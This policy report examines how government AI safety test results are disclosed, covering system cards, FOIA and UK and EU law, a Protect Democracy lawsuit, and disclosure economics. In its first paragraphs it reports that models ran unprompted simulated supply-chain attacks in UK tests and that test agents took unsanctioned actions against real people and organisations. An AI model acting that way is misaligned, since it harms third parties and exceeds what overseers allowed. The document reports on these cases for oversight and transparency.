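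UK AISI found the opposite in its own test, which measured how often a model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) without being asked. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Both results can be right, because a model can behave better on ordinary tasks and worse in a hacking exercise. But readers need both, and they had to wait more than three weeks for UK AISI's own account.

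A developer can also revise its card after publication. On 9 September OpenAI changed the alignment section of the Astra card, partly to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings. The change made the card more cautious, and OpenAI recorded it in a change log. Without a log, a developer could soften its summary of a government test and few readers would notice.

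The organisation of the Mythos Preview card could hide a government's role. Anthropic put a section of about two pages called "External testing" in the chapter on autonomy, before a separate chapter on cyber, and the heading doesn't show whether a government took part. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is far easier to find and use. It gives the number of attempts and the size of the computing budget, and explains that the simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

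OpenAI's account of the July 2026 incident, in which UK AISI's test agents acted against real targets, was not part of a system card, but it can be compared more closely with UK AISI's own account. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. It also noted that the testers hadn't explicitly told the agents what they could do with their live internet access, which UK AISI itself had identified as a possible cause. UK AISI described "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". OpenAI's version sounds milder partly because it covers only OpenAI's model, whereas UK AISI was also describing what Anthropic's Mythos 5 did. Each developer can describe its own part accurately without giving readers a full account of the incident.

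The simplest remedy is for the testing body to publish its own short summary on launch day, even if the full report comes later. The testing agreement could also let it correct any sentence about its work in the developer's system card. This right would be much narrower than the approval rights developers have sought over other people's reports.

### What a usable report must state

McCaslin and colleagues designed their STREAM checklist for chemical and biological tests, but readers need much the same information about any dangerous ability. At a minimum, a public report should state:

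- **The model version and the test date.** CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. It explained this in the report, so nobody has to guess whether the results apply to the product.
- **The access the testers had.** For the American models in the same report, CAISI switched off the outside filters but left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models. The scores might have been higher without those refusals. UK AISI's Mythos Preview post doesn't give the terms of access, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic had a right to review the text.
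- **The effort to draw out the model's abilities.** GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on each network attack, and the model was still improving at the limit. Its average of 22 steps out of 32 is therefore a minimum.
- **The sample size.** Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. "Mythos Preview can take over a company network" would be true but much less informative.
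- **The uncertainty.** By a standard formula, 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Kimi K3 later succeeded once in 10 attempts, which is compatible with about 2% to 40%. These results alone don't show that Mythos Preview is more reliable, although it also completed more steps on average.
- **What the testers left out.** CAISI excluded two benchmarks from its cost comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro and gave the reason for each. The GLM-5.2 report is less complete. It gives the number of harmful cyber requests in CAISI's private test, which was 30, but not the number of biology questions, although that number would help nobody build a weapon.

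More of this detail would have helped readers of the two July reports. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gave the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. The joint report, published six days later, gave it 24% on the same benchmark. CAISI explained in its report that it had rebuilt the benchmark in UK AISI's Inspect software and limited each attempt to 300 messages. The joint report doesn't describe its setup for the benchmark or mention the earlier score, so readers can't tell whether the two bodies set the test up differently, ran it again, or made a mistake.

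## Handling disclosure that the law requires or forbids

Governments chose to publish the twelve reports on named models. Members of the public can also demand official records that a government would rather withhold, and a testing agreement can't remove that right. In Washington Post v. HHS (1982), a US appeals court reasoned that if an agency could exempt a document just by promising to keep it confidential, agencies could avoid disclosure whenever they liked. Other laws forbid officials to release a company's secrets, even when they want to.

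### What the American law reaches

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Regulations of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) likewise make its non-exempt records available to any requester.

The Freedom of Information Act covers records that an agency created or obtained and still controls. That includes NIST's grading notes, but not the files of a private evaluator such as METR or a developer's document that a government tester read on a screen and never copied. An agency can therefore have fewer records subject to disclosure requests if it takes fewer copies, though it will struggle to defend its findings later.

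Whether FOIA applies also depends on where the testers work. It doesn't cover White House staff whose only job is to advise the president, but it does cover OSTP and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit described below. If officials from the American testing centre move to an office like those two, the public can still request their records, but it probably can't request anything they write in a purely advisory office.

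Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond to a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request, but many take far longer. The backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. At that speed, someone who asked for a model's test scores on launch day might receive them after the developer had replaced the model.

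### Four exemptions, and what they miss

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Courts can check whether officials followed the order's rules, but they usually defer to officials' predictions of harm. A government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which includes its own test results and marking guides.

Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information that another statute keeps secret. That statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding or specify what kind of information to withhold. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3.

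Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that is confidential and "obtained from a person". A company counts as a person here, but a federal agency doesn't.

Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act covers internal documents that a private party couldn't obtain from the agency in a lawsuit. These documents are mostly drafts and advice written before a decision, legal advice, and the president's confidential communications with advisers. The exemption would usually protect a draft evaluation report, or a memo arguing against publishing one. But it gives less protection to facts, so an agency would find it harder to withhold the scores in a draft than the recommendations.

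Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate. Since 2016, it has also had to foresee actual harm from disclosure before withholding anything, unless another law forbids the release. Under the Attorney General's 2022 guidelines, which OSTP's *FY26 Chief FOIA Officers Report* (2026) cites, agencies should confirm in their replies that they have considered this harm requirement.

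None of the four exemptions protects information simply because it is hazardous. In Milner v. Department of the Navy (2011), the Navy tried to withhold data and maps about explosives stored at a base in Washington State under Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court acknowledged the security concern but ruled that the exemption didn't apply, and suggested that the government could classify such information or ask Congress for a new law. An unclassified transcript in which a model gives good advice about a pathogen would raise the same problem.

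Secret test questions are also hard to fit into the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions. In Burka v. HHS (1996), the federal health department tried to use Exemption 5 to protect unpublished data from its research on smoking, and an appeals court rejected the argument. A testing body could argue that test questions are different, but it would have to persuade a judge. Agencies therefore have a reason to classify material that they might otherwise handle carefully without classifying it.

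### Argus Leader and the value of a promise

The leading case on confidential business information began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received through the food stamp programme. At the time, lower courts let the department withhold the figures only if disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and the newspaper won under that test.

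In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to three. It found that the wording of Exemption 4 does not mention substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

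A developer can meet the requirements of Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act without much difficulty, because it keeps its planned safeguards private and the testing agreement assures it of confidentiality. A promise of secrecy can't create an exemption, but it can satisfy the second of these requirements. The developer may no longer meet the first after launch, because it can't claim to keep a figure private once it has published that figure in a system card.

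The three dissenting justices would have required a genuine risk of harm to the company's economic or business interests. That requirement would suit AI testing better, since a developer would have to explain why an old score still needs protection. The foreseeable-harm rule of 2016 may partly restore it, but courts are still working out how the rule applies to business information.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of the employee's job. Courts have read the Act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, so an agency generally can't choose to release information that the exemption covers. A company that learns of a planned release can object and, if the agency persists, sue to stop it.

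The Act also covers information that an official obtains through an "examination or investigation", whether or not the company supplied it, so it might cover a test result. When no exemption applies, FOIA authorizes disclosure, so an official who releases a score in response to a request is safe. An official who publishes the same score on the agency's own initiative may be less sure of having legal authority, which is another reason to put the right to publish in the testing agreement.

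### Who supplied a test score?

Suppose someone requests the results of the hypothetical Heron evaluation. Heron solved 62 of 100 private cyber tasks, and its developer, Calder, wants the score kept secret. The score is commercial information, and Calder has kept it private. But Calder didn't supply it to the government, because the testers produced it by running the test.

Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System (2010) favours the requester. After the financial crisis, journalists asked for the names of banks that had taken emergency loans and the amounts. The central bank argued that this information came from the borrowers. An appeals court disagreed because a bank only applies for a loan, and the lender decides whether to grant it. By the same reasoning, a test score comes from the agency that ran the test, not from the AI developer.

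Calder could answer with Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA (2023), a closer comparison. After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, a passengers' group asked for the records behind the aviation regulator's decision to let the aircraft fly again. An appeals court let the regulator withhold Boeing's technical submissions, along with any of the regulator's own comments that would have revealed what Boeing had submitted. A government document can therefore qualify for Exemption 4 to the extent that a reader could use it to work out the company's secrets.

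The answer will probably differ from one finding to another. Nobody can reconstruct Heron's design from "62 of 100", so the score looks releasable once the model is public. Calder clearly supplied the figure for its planned monitoring system. The successful jailbreak falls in between, because the testers wrote it but a competitor might be able to infer from it how the safeguard works.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) could close this gap for the developer. The statute governing CRADAs lets the laboratory protect joint results as if the company had supplied them, and an agency could withhold those results under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. The statute doesn't need to cite the exemption because it predates the 2009 rule requiring such citations. This protection doesn't apply if the developer's agreement is only a memorandum, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's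 appear to be.

Congress could also write a secrecy rule specifically for AI testing. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment in June that shows what such a rule might look like. The amendment would protect submissions to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, and "any information derived from such submission" that would reveal their substance. A similar rule for AI tests would block most requests for jailbreaks and safeguard details, though it might not cover a score alone.

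### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The main legal fight so far has been about the rules for testing, not the results. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent almost identical requests to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the text of the new framework for reviewing models before release, the companies involved, and its legal authority. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched in July through which the government and AI companies coordinate on fixing software flaws.

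Protect Democracy stated in its complaint that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds, and it sent no request to NIST. Even a complete victory would therefore not reveal any scores or explain why CAISI's reports stopped.

The organisation asked the agencies to speed up their handling of its request, which the law allows when there is an urgent need to inform the public. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The office is new to this work and had published its proposed rules for handling such requests only in March. The Treasury and the export bureau didn't respond within the ten days allowed, and OSTP wanted the request delivered another way.

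Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would require the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month, with an index justifying anything they withheld.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues for fast disclosure because each new model that goes through the review is another use of rules that the public can't examine in time. California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Congress was deciding whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September and which a senior official had called essential to GOLD EAGLE. Judges in Washington have sometimes ordered fast disclosure on similar grounds, including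 the disclosure of records about the census before the count ended.

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's position that parts of the evaluation process legitimately need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. That is a good reason to withhold the tests, but it doesn't explain why the names of the participating companies or the legal basis for the scheme should be secret.

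Outside the court, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had also asked the White House to release the framework, Semafor reported in September. Smaller and open-source AI companies had a commercial reason to want it released. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that they worried customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

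The first records arrived by mid-September, 132 pages with almost all of the text greyed out. Marcus, who published images of them, found little except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then reached an agreement, and in a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that companies had received, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get models early, and the legal authority for both programmes. Narrowing a request is usually sensible because the agency has less to search and the requester gets the important records sooner, but in this case it produced no records.

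### Thirty records withheld in full

On 30 October, ONCD replied for all four agencies that every record they had found was exempt from disclosure. The Information, which saw the letter, confirmed the refusal. The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which links to the letter and index on Protect Democracy's website. The counts below depend on that website's reading of the index.

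| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's claims over the seven-page framework look the weakest. The lawsuit quotes Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), in which a White House official discussing the framework on 3 August told a reporter that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The June order doesn't classify the framework either. Less than three months later, the government claimed the exemption for classified information.

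There are several ways to reconcile the two. The official may have been imprecise, or the seven pages may include a threshold that was already classified. Officials can also classify a document after someone has requested it. Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which sets out the usual rules, allows this if a senior official takes personal responsibility for classifying each document. It also forbids classification to avoid embarrassment or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. A judge would want to know who classified the framework and when.

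According to Bot Mutiny, the letter warned that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Under the 2009 order, information is Top Secret if its release would cause "exceptionally grave damage" and Secret if it would cause "serious damage". At either level, company staff would normally have needed security clearances to read the framework. White House staff went over it with several companies on 4 August, four days after the date on the document.

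That meeting also weakens the claim under Exemption 5, which covers internal documents. In Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency's correspondence with outside groups wasn't internal when those groups were pursuing their own interests. The government seems to have accepted this for the 28 messages to AI labs, since it didn't claim Exemption 5 for them. Unless the companies saw a different text, much the same objection applies to the claim for the framework.

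The government might have more success claiming the presidential communications privilege, which can cover finished documents as well as drafts. But in Center for Effective Government v. State Department (2013), a trial judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely as a working policy. That decision doesn't bind other trial judges, and the framework may have circulated less widely than the directive.

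The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the 2015 information-sharing act, whose approaching expiry Protect Democracy had cited as a reason to hurry. The act protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government, such as a description of a software flaw. A government policy document does not seem to fit either category. The messages about trusted partners might contain some protected information, but a list of customers is not a cyber threat indicator.

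Exemption 4 fits the 28 messages much better. The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. A customer list is a classic business secret. Protect Democracy could answer that approving a partner is a government decision, like the central bank's decision to make a loan. Even if that argument fails, the agencies could probably release the number of partners, or the date of each approval, without identifying anyone's customers.

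Exemption 5 ordinarily covers drafts of executive orders, but it is odd that the government identified this one as the record of the legal authority for both programmes. This suggests that the government either found no finished document on the subject or didn't consider one responsive. The index also lists nothing about the terms of GOLD EAGLE, though these were one of the four categories.

The agencies claimed that they couldn't separate out a single releasable passage, even though a public order already states the framework's purpose and 30-day access period. The 2009 order requires officials to mark which portions of a classified document are classified, so separating them shouldn't take long. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether any of them can be released.

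Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November. If the parties don't settle, the government will have to defend each claim with sworn statements, which may at least disclose when officials classified the framework.

### Questions from Congress

By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. No public answer is known.

FOIA does not justify such silence, because the Act expressly gives no authority to withhold information from Congress. But the executive branch has long distinguished between a committee, which can issue a subpoena, and an individual member, whom it treats much like a member of the public. It can therefore easily ignore a letter from a few members of the minority party. A committee that wanted the missing assessments could demand them from the Commerce Department and read the sensitive parts in a closed session. It could also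 ask developers for the feedback they received from government testers.

Protect Democracy argued that Congress couldn't oversee the programme because its members, like the public, hadn't seen the framework's rules or the programme's legal basis.

### How British law would treat the same findings

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also gives anyone a right to request records. UK AISI is part of DSIT, so requests for its records go to the department. A dissatisfied requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

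Under section 24, the department can withhold information when this is required to safeguard national security, but it must also show that the public interest in withholding outweighs the interest in disclosure. Section 23 has no such balancing test and protects anything supplied by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so its contributions to a UK AISI report are much easier to withhold than UK AISI's own work.

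Section 41 protects information that the department obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that the person could sue over. As with Exemption 4 in the United States, this raises the question of whether a test score was obtained from someone else. A developer would struggle to keep its whole agreement with UK AISI secret under section 41, though particular technical details in it might qualify. In a 2006 case about Ryanair's deal with a public airport in Derry, a tribunal decided that a contract between two parties is not information that one of them obtained from the other.

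Section 43 is more useful to the department because it applies whatever the source of the information. It covers trade secrets and any information whose disclosure would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, again subject to a public interest test. Disclosing a poor safety score before launch would probably meet the harm requirement. After launch, the developer could still argue that disclosure would drive customers away, but customers' need to know about a danger is a strong reason to disclose.

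British law also has an exemption, section 38, that American testers lack. It covers information likely to endanger someone's health or safety, so an official can withhold a dangerous biology transcript without classifying it. Another exemption, section 22A, can protect unfinished research that an authority plans to publish.

| Finding about Heron | Likely result in the US | Likely result in the UK |
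|---|---|---|
| Score on private cyber tasks, after launch | Release, unless a CRADA protects it | Release, unless the commercial harm outweighs the public interest |
| Calder's own figure for its planned monitoring system | Withhold under Exemption 4 | Withhold under section 41 or 43 |
| Dangerous but unclassified biology transcript | No exemption clearly fits | Withhold under section 38 |
| Jailbreak that still works | Uncertain, unless officials classify it | Withhold under section 24, 38 or 43, depending on the harm |
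| Weapons answer confirmed with classified knowledge | Withhold under Exemption 1 | Withhold under section 24, and section 23 if it came from GCHQ |

These are predictions based on the wording of the Act and on cases about other public bodies, because there is no well-known decision by the Commissioner or a tribunal on a UK AISI test result.

A request could also challenge the government's refusal to give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing. The department can refuse to confirm that it holds a record only if confirmation would itself cause one of the harms in the Act. That is hard to argue after a developer has announced the test in its own system card. A minister answering a question in Parliament has no comparable legal duty to justify a refusal.

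### Compulsory testing in the European Union

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model. The office can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can hire outside experts to do the testing and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means.

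A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

Neither article requires the Commission to publish what it finds. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information, as well as security interests and the effectiveness of investigations. The Commission must request only the data it strictly needs and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Article 78 still lets authorities exchange information and warn others of a danger. They can also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

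The publication rules are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to send the AI Office a full report on each of its most capable models. It also agrees to publish a summary if and to the extent that the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level, and the developer can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

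That condition gives the developer a lot of discretion, since the developer writes the summary and makes the first judgment about whether anyone needs one. The Code is better on outside evaluators. A full report should include any available reports from them, while respecting confidentiality and leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their own findings. But this covers evaluators who work with the developer, not tests by the AI Office.

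Members of the public can ask the Commission for its documents under Regulation 1049/2001. It must refuse if disclosure would harm public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In competition cases, EU courts have let the Commission presume that releasing any part of an investigation file would cause harm, so it doesn't have to examine each document.

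The Commission may ask for the same presumption over its AI files. A requester could point to PTC Therapeutics v. EMA (2020), in which the EU's highest court upheld the medicines regulator's decision to release a clinical study report over the company's objection. The court required the company to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it, and did not accept general claims about competition. A safety test of an AI model is more like a drug trial than a cartel investigation. But if the test is part of a case that could end in a fine, the Commission can argue that the cartel comparison fits better, at least until the case ends.

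When testing is compulsory, a developer can't respond to an unwelcome report by withholding its next model, so the strongest commercial argument for secrecy mostly disappears. The Commission still benefits from cooperation, since engineers who help willingly are more useful than those who do the legal minimum. It also has duties that a voluntary tester may not have, such as respecting the developer's right to defend itself. If it publishes before the developer has replied, it could appear to have already reached a verdict.

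The Commission isn't known to have published the result of any test under Article 92. Its enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it is hard to tell from this how open it will be. So far, the voluntary systems in the United States and Britain have produced more public test results than the EU's compulsory one.

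## Judging how far to trust a published result

Most new AI models have no published government report. The government may not have tested the model, the report may be late, or someone may have decided to keep the result private. How much a missing report should worry a reader depends on the rules for publishing results. Those rules also affect how far to trust a reassuring report, because a testing body that publishes mostly good news will make any industry look safe.

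### Why silence can be bad news

The basic argument comes from two economics papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Grossman and Milgrom considered a seller who can prove a product's quality at no cost and whose buyers know that the seller has the proof. They concluded that buyers will treat silence as a sign of the worst quality, so nearly every seller will disclose.

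Suppose ten developers have safety scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and each knows only its own score. If all of them stay silent, readers can only assume the average, which is 55. Every developer with a score above 55 then gains by publishing. Those still silent have scores of 10 to 50, with an average of 30, so the developers with 40 and 50 publish too. That leaves 10, 20 and 30, with an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. The developer with 20 then publishes as well, because readers would otherwise assume 15. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and everyone can work out its score.

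This argument fails if readers don't know whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Dye (1985) made this point about company managers and investors in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Investors can't assume the worst about every silent manager, because some have no news, so a manager with bad news can hide it by staying silent.

A simple version of Dye's model shows how much this protects bad results. Let scores fall anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and let *p* be the chance that a developer has a test result. In equilibrium, developers publish only scores above some cutoff *x*, and *x* is also the average score that readers expect from a silent developer. Measured as a fraction of 100, the cutoff solves

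p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

If half of developers have a result, the cutoff for publishing is about 41, so a developer with a lower score can withhold it and readers will assume a score of 41. If 90% have a result, the cutoff falls to 24. It reaches zero only when every developer has a result and everyone knows that. Grossman and Milgrom described this case.

Real audiences are also more trusting than the audiences in these models. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and a second player guessed it. The first player gained from high guesses and the second from accurate ones. The first players hid low numbers, and the second players guessed too high when they were told nothing. Film studios benefit from the same mistake.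 Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied about 1,300 films and found that films studios hid from critics before release earned more in American cinemas than comparable films, although the hidden films tended to be worse.

### What silence means when one model in ten has a serious problem

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 models have a serious problem, and the test always finds it. The testing body publishes 90% of clean results and 30% of serious ones.

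If the government publishes 810 of 900 clean results and 30 of 100 results that show a serious problem, 160 of the 1,000 tested models have no published report, and 70 of those have a serious problem. If everyone knows that all 1,000 models were tested, they can infer that a model without a report has a 44% chance of a serious problem, more than four times the chance for a model picked at random.

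Now suppose the government tests only half of the 1,000 models, and nobody outside knows which. It publishes 405 clean results and 15 serious ones, leaving 580 models with no report. Of these, 500 were never tested, so a missing report is weaker evidence of a serious problem. If the government published no results for any model, a missing report would tell readers nothing.

| Situation | Models with no report | Of these, with a serious problem | Chance of a serious problem |
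|---|---|---|---|
| The government tests every model, and everyone knows it | 160 | 70 | 44% |
| The government tests half, and nobody knows which | 580 | 85 | 15% |
| The government publishes nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The published reports also make dangerous models seem rarer than they are. In the case where the government tests everything, it publishes 840 reports, and only 30 of them describe a serious problem. Anyone who judged the industry by those reports would conclude that one model in 28 was dangerous, when the true figure is one in ten.

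Real tests also miss some problems. If the test found only 70 of the 100 serious problems, the other 30 models would look clean, and the government would publish 27 of them as clean. It would still publish 810 truly clean results, so a model with a clean report would have about a 3% chance of a serious problem. That is much lower than 10%, but UK AISI had good reason to write, in an early account of its work, that the science was too young for its tests to certify a model as safe.

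### Whose bad news?

The example depends on the assumption that whoever controls publication dislikes serious findings. That is a fair assumption when a developer can veto a finding that its safeguards are weak, because developers don't want people to know that their models are easy to jailbreak.

Missing results are harder to interpret when they concern ability. A report that a model can break into computer networks is alarming, but customers also learn from it that the model is very good at programming, so the developer might be happy to see it published. If results on a model's cyber abilities are not published, that could even mean they were disappointing. Readers should therefore draw a stronger conclusion from missing safeguard results than from missing ability results.

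A government's preferences can also reverse what a missing result implies. The American centre has published mostly on Chinese models, under an administration that wants to show an American lead. If the centre would gladly publish a poor result for a Chinese model, its silence about such a model is weak evidence that the model did well. Silence about an American model may suggest that the model did badly, or may just reflect the halt in publication that began in 2026.

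Readers can't calculate how much the absence of a published result reveals in any particular case, because outsiders don't know the publication rates for clean and serious results. The American centre's overall rate could be anywhere from under 5% to just over half. The rates of 90% and 30% are useful mainly for seeing which facts would matter most if someone disclosed them.

### Selective publication in AI and in medicine

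The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a commercial leaderboard. Users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that a few large developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

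Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If luck typically moves a score up or down by 10 points (a standard deviation of 10), the highest of 27 will on average be about 20 points too high. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received different scores. The site's operators disputed how large the effect was in practice. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

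This shows that AI developers will select results when the rules let them. It is weaker evidence about government tests, because the site measures popularity and no official wrote its reports. But a government could face a similar problem if a developer chooses which version to send. The AI Security Institute once considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the final version but are available earlier. A developer with several candidates for the proxy could send the one that behaved best.

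In September 2026, ten House members from both parties wrote that the country couldn't rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Their example was OpenAI, which didn't know for about a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A company may also be silent because it hasn't found the problem yet.

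Medicine has much better numbers, because the US drug regulator receives trial results whether or not anyone publishes them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the regulator's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals published. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published three of those as negative or questionable and 11 as if they were positive, and never published the other 22.

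A doctor who read only the journals would have seen positive results in 94% of the trials, but the regulator judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Of the 23 trials missing from the journals, 22 had negative or questionable results, so anyone who knew that a trial had taken place but couldn't find it in the journals could be almost certain that it hadn't gone well.

Reporting of antidepressant trials later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. Between the older and newer drugs, Congress had begun requiring companies to register many trials in advance and post their results. The study can't prove that the law caused the improvement, because journals and companies had also changed their policies.

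The comparison holds well for incentives, since a drug company and an AI developer both want to publish good results and withhold bad ones. It holds less well for the reasons to withhold, because a failed antidepressant trial, like a car crash test, contains no hazardous detail, while a serious AI test result can. A testing body therefore has legitimate reasons to publish fewer serious results than clean ones, and honest officials could produce the pattern in the invented example. AI tests also have no public equivalent of the regulator's files, so outsiders can't count the missing results.

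### Bank stress tests

In a bank stress test, a regulator estimates how much money each bank would lose in a severe recession. Regulators choose which banks to test and often name them in advance, so a bank can't later pretend it wasn't tested.

In May 2009, American regulators published results for 19 named banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Investors could see which banks were weak and what the remedy was. Europe's tests did less to restore confidence. In July 2010, European regulators tested 91 banks and failed seven. Ireland's largest banks were among those that passed, but by November the country needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the next European test, in July 2011, but governments had to break it up that October.

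Publishing every result doesn't help if the test is too easy. Bank regulators did improve their stress tests in 2011 by publishing more than 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of government bonds. Analysts who thought the official scenario was too mild could then use their own assumptions. The closest equivalent in AI testing would be to publish the full setup and the score for each task, so that readers could leave out tasks they found unrealistic.

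Bank testing also offers a precedent for keeping methods secret. The Federal Reserve long kept parts of its models private, partly so that banks wouldn't rearrange their holdings to suit the test. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the models and take comments on them. These models are sets of equations that experts can criticise without ruining them, so they are more like an AI tester's scoring rules than the tester's exam questions. The main difference from AI testing is that regulators have legal power over banks, which can't withdraw from supervision when they dislike a report.

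### Does it matter who chooses the tester?

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat traditionally hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this for a random half of 473 factories. These factories got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and another team repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The factories then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected honest reports.

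The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. It is still closely comparable to private AI evaluation, since developers choose most of the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims "rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors", and proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. That claim leaves out the government tests, but the proposed clearinghouse closely resembles the central fund in Gujarat.

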